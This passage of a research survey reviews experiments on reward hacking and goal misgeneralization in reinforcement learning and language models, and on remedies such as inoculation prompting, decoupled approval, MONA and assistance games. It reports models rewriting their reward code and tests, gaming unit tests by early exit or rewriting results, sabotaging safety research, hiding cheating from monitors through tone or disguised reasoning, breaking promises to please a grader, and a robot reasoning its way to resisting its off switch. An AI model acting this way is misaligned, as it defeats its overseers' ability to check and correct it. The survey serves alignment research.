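Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during optimisation. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with a single round. Four rounds should therefore bring twice the benefit of two. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The benefit also cannot keep growing indefinitely, because more rounds mean a shorter distance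 in each, and the formula fails for very short distances.

Repeated retraining worked much less well against alignment tampering. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, each time adding comparisons of answers from the best policy of the previous round. The word "AI" spread about equally fast in each of the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth, but by then quality was also improving more slowly.

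The delay occurred because nearly every answer contained the word "AI" by the end of the first round, so most new pairs compared two answers that both had it. The reward model cannot learn from such pairs that the word is irrelevant. They only dilute the earlier pairs that made it look valuable. When two answers were otherwise similar and only one contained "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. Its labels on such pairs would have corrected the reward model, but the policy seldom produced them.

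In the Atari games, by contrast, an exploit earned no points, so a rater comparing it with ordinary play could rate it lower. New comparisons correct an error only if the policy still produces a better alternative and the rater recognises it as better. When either condition fails, retraining may lead to what Wang and colleagues call convergence on shared blind spots.

Another possible repair is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. This might catch errors that a quick judgement misses, such as a confident answer to the wrong question. None of the experiments described here measured whether this delays over-optimisation. Alignment tampering suggests one limit to what it could achieve. GPT-4.1 and the human raters were mostly right to prefer the answers containing "AI", because those answers were better. More careful reasoning about each pair would have led to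 much the same choices, and so to similarly biased data.

### What a simulated human leaves out

The gold reward model is also a neural network with errors of its own, as an example from Gao and colleagues illustrates. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a description of how potholes let in water and damage vehicles, and the gold model scored it 0.55. The experiment therefore counted the pothole answer as better, although scores for a single question are noisy.

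For some purposes this does not matter. A gold model can judge hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply, and it can score answers far from the original policy, which is where over-optimisation happens. It also lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of comparisons or the size of the proxy, so it is useful for studying errors caused by a reward model having too little data or capacity. The general shape of the curves, a rise followed by a fall, is probably more reliable than the exact point where the fall begins.

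Experimenters usually imitate human error by reversing labels at random. This is a poor substitute for people's consistent mistakes, because it adds noise but not bias. The Atari raters who rewarded hitting the ball, for example, were wrong in the same direction every time.

A gold model may also share errors with the proxies, particularly if they come from the same model family or were trained on the same data. A shared error is then measured as real quality. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they found less reward hacking with an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models than with one that was not. Experiments with closely related models may therefore underestimate over-optimisation.

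Finally, these experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so they cannot show a policy learning to mislead the people who judge it. If a policy finds an answer that the gold model scores too highly, the experiment records an improvement.

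## Experiments in which language models learn to cheat during training

Reward-model experiments measure how far a score drifts from quality. They provide little evidence about whether the policy has learned one trick or a more general tendency to cheat. To find out, researchers train a policy in a setting where cheating is rewarded, then test it in a different one. This work grew out of research on a video game in which the reward was correct and the policy did not cheat.

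### The wrong goal from a correct reward

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The program that computed the reward had rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. Like the delivery robot that follows green signs, the agents had learned a different goal that coincided with the intended one in training, something closer to going right.

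An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, shows why this control matters. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

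Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The failure was harder to fix in mazes. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, and nobody could have predicted from the reward that it would choose by colour rather than shape.

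So the predicted failure does occur, at least in small networks that learn a game from scratch. Fixing it takes little effort if the designers know which two goals training has failed to separate and can build cases where they differ. This is easy with a coin and a wall, but much harder with being honest and seeming honest, because the person or program giving the reward would have to tell the two apart.

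### From flattery to tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) whether a language model that learns small cheats will go on to larger ones. They ordered the tasks by how serious the possible cheating was. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The last task gave it access to a mock version of the code that computed its reward, and the researchers never trained it on that task.

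After training on the earlier tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A control model, trained only to be helpful, did neither in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, it would have rewritten its reward about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

This experiment is close to one that could decide between Cohen's and Turner's views, since the model had never tampered with its reward before and doing so would cause no harm. The result doesn't clearly support either view. Cohen's argument is about agents that recognise how to take over their reward and judge it worth trying, and this model tried in only about one of every 730 trials. But a model with no practice in cheating never tried, which fits Turner's view that agents carry forward the habits that training has strengthened.

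The setup was very artificial. The researchers arranged the tasks so that each cheat was a step towards the next, and they left the reward code where the model could see it. They also designed the exploitable scoring rules that rewarded cheating. During the same training, a learned preference model rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers to ordinary requests, but this did not prevent the tampering.

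### Cheating on real training tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic removed part of that artificiality in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They used real coding tasks from the training of Claude, Anthropic's own model, though they picked ones they knew to be vulnerable. The reward was a program's verdict on whether the code passed its tests. Three cheats worked:

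- ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran;
- returning an object that reports itself equal to anything a test compares it with;
- adding a file that rewrites the test results.

The researchers told the model about these cheats, so it did not have to discover them. In one version of the experiment, they continued training a pretrained model on invented documents that described the cheats, a technique known as synthetic document fine-tuning. In the other, they described the cheats in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task. As one would expect, the model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

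The change spread further than people expected. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, the model's reasoning showed it hiding hostile aims behind a friendly answer. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, typically by writing a deliberately weak detector of cheating. It also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users. Training had not rewarded any of these behaviours, and they all became more common at about the point when the model began to cheat.

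Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Earlier work had already found it in models trained to imitate bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. The Anthropic study showed that reinforcement learning on realistic tasks could have a similar effect.

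Two comparisons suggest that the cheating itself caused the wider misbehaviour. When the researchers stopped the model from cheating, the misbehaviour did not develop. They also checked whether training on the invented documents could have caused it alone. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to use a particular set of documents, diluted until only 1% of the text described cheating, before this training had no effect on misalignment. In their own experiments, Jose and Stastny never found a dilution that removed the effect. Studies that implant knowledge this way therefore need to measure misalignment before reinforcement learning as well as after it.

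Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training, using RLHF with a learned reward and conversational prompts. The model became well behaved in conversation but stayed misaligned in agentic work, where it continued the sabotage. The failure resembles the one in CoinRun, because behaving well in chats and behaving well in general had earned the same reward, and the model learned the narrower of the two. Bengio, Metger and Baum's analysis would also predict this result for a model that can distinguish its alignment training from its work. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked much better, as scattering the coins had in CoinRun.

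The finding that chat-based training failed seems more reliable than the exact rates. The researchers selected vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them, so the experiment bypassed the limit Turner describes, that training can only reinforce what a policy tries. The experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how often normal training leads to that. Attempts with open models have also given uneven results. Some models learned to cheat reliably in many different ways but hardly changed on tests of character.

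Cotra expected a model to deceive its graders because deception earns more reward. Here cheating did earn more reward, but sabotage and hostile aims earned none. The most likely explanation is that the pretrained model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so reinforcing the cheating also brought out the bad character. If so, the association that made cheating dangerous came from pretraining, which optimists see mainly as a protection.

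### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If the wider misalignment comes from how the model interprets cheating, changing that interpretation should reduce it. In a method called inoculation prompting, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt during training saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

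The same program rewarded the same cheats in both cases, yet the resulting models were very different. This fits fairly well with Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to the action, which included a willingness to break rules when the extra line was absent, but was following instructions when it was present. The difference is hard to explain if training makes the reward the model's goal.

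*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation, in which inoculation ties the unwanted behaviour to a prompt that will not occur in normal use and so keeps the faulty part of the reward from affecting the deployed model. Both explanations may be true, but they have different implications. A model that has learned that this shortcut was innocent should be safe everywhere, whereas one that has learned to misbehave only after a certain kind of prompt could also misbehave after a similar one.

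#### Replications

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted that it could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. An honest solution would usually fail these tests, so the setup is harsher than Anthropic's. The control was the same environment with its loopholes patched. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop people installing a system that monitored it, and whether it would frame a colleague for a compliance violation.

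Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. But Jose and Stastny cite an earlier outside replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it used. The method evidently works for some models and setups, but nobody has established which ones.

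In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, and they can cheat by changing the program that checks their answer. Two small models from the Qwen family cheated in nearly every attempt when the training prompt included a sentence drawing attention to the loophole. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost never cheated. This unusually sharp difference is good news for anyone using the models normally, but it is also consistent with the models still having a tendency to cheat that the sentence would trigger.

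#### Forbidding it instead

An alternative is to tell the model not to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compared five instructions, ranging from requests to cheat to prohibitions on cheating, while training four models on code. Prohibiting cheating delayed and reduced it, but all four models still learned to cheat. Under the prohibitions, their written reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating.

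The researchers checked whether one of these models could still recognise cheating. It correctly classified the methods as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking. Bengio, Metger and Baum had argued that training would reinforce excuses along with the violations they excuse, and this is a very clear example, though it comes from a single model with about 7 billion parameters.

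#### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested more directly whether inoculation removes misbehaviour or only hides it. They fine-tuned models on bad examples, such as insecure code or obvious lies, with a prompt that made the behaviour seem acceptable. The models seemed to behave well on ordinary questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. A developer who trained a model with permission to cheat and later deployed it with a similarly worded ban could therefore trigger the cheating.

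Two other popular remedies had the same weakness. One is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another mixture, 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 25% when the prompt asked for the answer to be written as Python code.

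The remaining remedy was to train the model on good conversations afterwards. Even after 10,000 of them, GPT-4o or its successor GPT-4.1 was still misaligned on prompts that looked like code, much like Anthropic's model after its chat-based safety training. A clean result on a standard test is thus weak evidence of alignment if the test doesn't resemble the situation in which the bad training happened.

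These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, with no reward, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small and artificial. Reinforcement learning would probably give different results, because it trains a model on its own outputs, and inoculation generally left less hidden misalignment when the examples came from the model being trained. Adding written reasoning to the examples also reduced the misalignment, but neither change removed it completely.

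#### Inoculating in advance

A prompt works only if the developer controls the training in which the cheating happens. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents, which explained that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix faults. The training seemed to instil this view. The model's answers defended it under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating more than the original model's answers did.

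They then trained it where cheating earned reward, and it became more misaligned than a cheating model without the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them.

The same technique did succeed in creating a new association. After training on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link between two ideas more easily than they can break one already made in pretraining. They used one base model and far less text than a developer could use, so a larger effort might succeed in breaking such a link. For now, a model's stated opinion of cheating appears to be a poor predictor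 of how learning to cheat will change the model.

### Whether training makes models follow the grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research examined a real training run, the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 its abilities, rather than giving models a loophole as the earlier studies did. They took four copies saved at stages from early to late in the run, all without safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates their concern with a late copy that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

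Anecdotes like this can't show how common the behaviour is, and a model may follow its grader without writing anything about it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore relies on the method described earlier, of changing a model's beliefs with invented documents. It isn't enough to implant the belief that the grader likes, say, single quotation marks. A model that starts using them may have inferred that users like them too, and the team saw models make this kind of inference. So the documents always set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature $f$ and that the other party wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

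$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}(f \mid \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

The other party was the user community, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. Each saved copy of o3 needed 36 separate fine-tunings, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairings of the four parties and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late copies, though the increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This comparison is the study's most important control, because those gaps should also have grown if later copies were simply better at absorbing documents.

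Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the exercise with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| What the documents described | Early copy of o3 | Late copy of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
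| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early copy and about 68 for the late one. The late copy was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. It became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but the leadership's wishes did not have this effect. A test that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

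To check the method, the team applied it to models when they already knew whom each had learned to please. The method was mostly right, although it showed a model trained to please users still slightly favouring the grader in three of four tests. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average gap on one style feature from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

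The documents never mentioned the cheats these two models had learned. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models that cheat learn a transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. How far the strategy transfers evidently varies a lot between models.

Jose and Stastny's results are a reason for caution, since this method relies on implanted beliefs working like real ones. Comparing copies from the same run is safer than drawing conclusions from a single gap, because faults in the documents are the same for every copy. But the experiment covered only one run of one model, tested mostly on short tasks, and vigji's similar test found no such trend in Olmo 3.

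For o3, at least, the result is closer to Cotra's prediction than to Turner's. Training on outcomes, which was not meant to teach anything about graders, made the model more inclined to follow a grader over its developers. This does not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, because a model that follows graders to protect some other aim would produce the same result. The experiment also did not test whether o3 would seize control of its reward.

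### Where the result depends on the environment

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that larger models with more thorough safety training resist bad incentives better on some tasks but not others. They trained 11 open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. The reward was learned, with a language model predicting how pleased each user would be.

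Half the users were easy to exploit, because they rewarded answers that were bad for them. One, an aspiring fashion model, was considering smoking to stay thin, and a trained chatbot replied "Go for it!" The other half wanted sound advice and served as the control. The experiment measured how much more harmfully a chatbot treated the exploitable users than the others, as graded by a different AI judge. A chatbot that had become equally worse for everyone would show no difference.

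The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and this difference. A value of 1 would mean that larger models were always more exploitative, and −1 that they were always less so.

| Task | How the model could recognise exploitable users | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | The prompt described them as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General advice about harmful habits | From the way they wrote | +0.81 |
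| Political questions | From the way they wrote | +0.72 |

Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as the role given to the model and whether it had to infer who was exploitable. One plausible explanation is that large models take more care when a vulnerability is described, while small models may not pick up subtle cues well enough to exploit them. The exact correlations are shaky because they come from only 11 models in a few families, but the change of direction is large enough to take seriously.

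This makes Cotra's argument more specific. Greater ability led to more selective flattery when success depended on working out what the rater wanted, but when the vulnerability was spelled out, larger models found harmless ways to earn high rewards. Most safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong. A test of sycophancy did, but only when the exploit required guessing what the user wanted to hear.

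The training method also mattered, because each model learned only from its own answers, five per prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this partly protects models from learning to cheat, as Turner's point about exploration would suggest, and that training on answers from elsewhere bypasses the protection. The protection should be weaker in long commercial training runs than in this one, which used 600 prompts.

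In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a program computes the reward from work done in a simulated workplace, so there is no judge to flatter. The instructions state the rules. The researchers kept only tasks where they could verify that the job could be done within the rules and that at least one way of breaking them earned more than any way of following them. The first condition removes a common objection to such experiments, that the model had no honest way to succeed. As a control, the researchers could widen the model's permissions and leave everything else unchanged, so that the same actions became legitimate.

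In one study, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was trained on task reward alone. One kind of task set a limit on calls to an outside service, which the model was able to exceed. After training, it did more real work, partly by exceeding that limit. In another kind of task, it had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Its score approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse. Both count as cheating, but a check on the quality of the work would have revealed a problem only in the repair task. In the task with limited calls, the reward accurately measured useful work, and optimising it still taught the model to break rules.

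When such tasks made up only a quarter of the training mixture, the rate of profitable violations on one task still reached 97.9% after 128 updates. A developer who removed most of the bad incentives from a training set might therefore still end up with a model that cheats almost whenever cheating is profitable. Training also produced violations on tasks where the researchers had seen none beforehand.

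Subtracting a penalty for recorded violations made models keep the rules far more often, as Bengio, Metger and Baum's inequality predicts for a monitor that catches every violation. The inequality cannot be used to predict whether such a model will also behave well on new kinds of task. The researchers trained one model with the penalty on tasks about limited resources, then tested it on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence changed during the task. It completed 89.1% of them without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on task reward alone. Both models did all the work required, so the improvement did not come from refusing to act. The model trained with the penalty also adapted when its instructions widened its permissions, which suggests that it had learned to take account of the rules as well as to avoid particular actions.

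## Tests of training methods meant to remove the incentive to cheat

A penalty for cheating works only when something detects the cheating. A more ambitious aim is to train the policy so that undetected cheating earns no reward either. Several proposals try to do this by changing which consequences of an action count towards its reward, or by treating the reward as something the agent has to work out. Inoculation prompting doesn't meet this aim because cheating still earns reward, and a better reward model only leaves fewer mistakes to exploit.

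### Asking about one action while taking another

The idea grew out of work on reward tampering, which Everitt and colleagues studied using causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to bring something about only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is optimising. Designers can remove the incentive by breaking the chain, however capable the agent is. One way is to have the agent judge every possible future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing a more generous one.

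*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, suited to ordinary deep reinforcement learning, that is meant to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. The method uses approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action with its later consequences already taken into account. The agent learns to take the action with the highest approval now, without adding up future ratings. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and it trains only on that rating.

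Suppose a robot can either tidy a room, which its supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. At first it does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the robot took, tidying scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so training reinforces pressing. With decoupling, the supervisor rates an action the robot asks about, and the robot presses the button half the time whichever action that is. The button therefore adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. Tidying scores 6 on average and pressing scores 5, so tidying keeps its true lead of 1.

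Uesato and colleagues proved that this method works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating, though they consider that assumption too strong for many real situations. The method can fail if taking an action raises the ratings of that action in particular, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing them.

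| What the agent was trained on | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered where the agent could not alter it | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate and lost about 7% of the return. A version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, did worse, with 12% tampering and a return of 11.9.

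Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time, without any decoupling. This removed the agent's incentive to seek out the blocks, although the agent still threw any it met on the way to the apples.

The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

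In most cases, these results come from only two training runs per method. The supervisor, a network that had learned from the true reward, was also unusually good. *REALab* (2020), which introduced the simulated world, notes that tampering is less likely there than in reality because the blocks play little part in the task.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied one-step optimisation to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the whole return, MONA favours the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

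$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the update rule that Turner discussed, this sum replaces the return $R$, so later rewards no longer strengthen an earlier action. The method therefore does not depend on whether the agent wants reward.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the payoff requires at least two steps. MONA works even if the overseer does not recognise the scheme, as long as the first step looks no better to them than an honest alternative.

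In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. A second model graded the tests for correctness, with no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Some invented scores show how the two training methods differ:

| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
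|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests and an honest attempt | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial tests and code that only passes them | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares total rewards, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step by comparing only 0.09 with 0.08, leaving out the 1.00 that trivial tests make easy to get.

The real models behaved accordingly. Given a sorting problem after about 500 training steps, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that training had something to improve.

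The result also depends on the grader. If trivial and thorough tests had received equal scores, MONA would not have steered the model towards either. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in an interview (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan 2025) that the grader probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests even without being asked to. He considers this a fair imitation of a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing why. The team did not test a grader that rewarded only correctness.

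In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model scored 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

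The ordinary model scored well above that. It described the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then based its decision on the tone. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then score with both. MONA agents pushed in one box, whereas ordinary agents learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so in about the time a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove cheating that an agent has already learned, as well as steer exploration away from it.

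Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

#### An outside check

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the simplest version of the camera experiment and checked the original team's published data for the neural-network version. In those data, ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents never cheated and completed the task properly in 99.9% of cases.

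Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's overseer also learned to predict cheating and subtracted that prediction from its approval. It therefore needed examples of cheating, which MONA is supposed to prevent without having to detect it. The experiment does not settle whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

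#### Where schemes can still pay

MONA does not address cheating within a single step, such as flattery in a single reply. In the coding experiment, some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers penalised long code to discourage this. To catch cheating of this kind, raters need to judge individual steps better, perhaps with help from AI.

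The length of a step therefore matters a lot. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For example, a research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of for a day before someone judges its results. The safe length shrinks as agents become more capable, and nobody knows by how much.

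The source of the approval also matters. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality influenced the decisions again. An overseer who consults an accurate forecast has a similar problem, because the forecast may predict a high score without showing that the score comes from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether the overseer understands why an action should help, rather than on its observed results.

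Under MONA, an AI can still exploit flaws in how the overseer imagines the future. Filan, drawing on a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, gave the example of an AI writing the first paragraph of a book. If the overseer imagines a successful book and overlooks that it will be propaganda, they will reward the first step towards propaganda. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a disposition to scheme that the model picked up elsewhere could remain.

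### Rewarding sound steps

Another proposal, called process supervision, is to score the reasoning along the way as well as the final answer. According to Lindner, the term usually means scoring each step and still training the model to maximise the total, though some people once used it for what is now called MONA.

Training on the total reward preserves the incentive for multi-step cheating, because an early step still gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. In the invented coding scores, the step reward is 0.01 higher for thorough tests than for trivial ones, but trivial tests gain 0.30 more at the next step. The grader would have to lower the score for trivial tests by more than another 0.29 to make thorough tests the better strategy. The coding and loan experiments are direct evidence of this problem, because the ordinary models received the same step-by-step scores as the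 MONA models and still cheated.

Scoring steps can work when the checker is hard to fool, like the program that detected violations in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. The apple-collecting agent, by contrast, found a way around a learned detector. The difference probably has more to do with the quality of the check than with whether it applies to steps or outcomes.

In one run of the loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality in its summary. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training. Removing a monitor from the reward is therefore not enough to keep a model's reasoning open.

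The 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax* is more optimistic. It attributes part of the success of OpenAI's o1 models to rewarding each step of reasoning, and cites a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But even if o1 was trained that way, it differed from earlier models in other respects. Resisting jailbreaks is also different from not cheating on a task, so the result is weak evidence about whether step rewards reduce cheating.

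### An agent that is unsure what people want

Under MONA and decoupled approval, the agent still learns to maximise a number it receives. In an assistance game, the assistant instead has to infer what to maximise. It shares a reward function with a person, but only the person knows what that function is. The assistant starts with many hypotheses about the function and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. If someone building a house reaches for a blue brick, the assistant considers it more likely that they want blue walls.

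An agent could treat a rating or a press of the "good" button only as evidence of how well the world is going. In Cohen's example of the box and the camera, such an agent would gain nothing by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera, because it would learn nothing about the world from the number on the paper. Uesato and colleagues note that uncertainty about the designers' preferences gives an agent a reason to keep its feedback reliable, but they add that the approach needs accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks.

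#### The off switch

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others illustrated the idea with a game about an off switch. A robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the robot is 60% confident that its plan is good. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always recognises a bad plan and stops it, waiting for the person's decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

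The main objection is that the uncertainty runs out. The more the robot learns, the less it gains by waiting, and people make mistakes. The table adds a person who judges plans correctly 95% of the time:

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
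| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With these stakes, the robot prefers to wait only while its confidence is below the person's reliability. Once it is 99% confident, it estimates that it would do better by preventing the person from interfering.

If the robot's confidence is justified, this isn't a disaster, because the robot is right more often than the person. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong, which can happen if none of its hypotheses includes something people care about, or if it misunderstands how people make mistakes. In OpenAI's grasping experiment, a robot that assumed the raters could see the scene perfectly would conclude that they wanted the hand between the object and the camera, and further approvals would make it more confident. Designers would have to get both the hypotheses and the model of human error right, which may be almost as hard as getting a reward right.

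#### Assistance games at a larger scale

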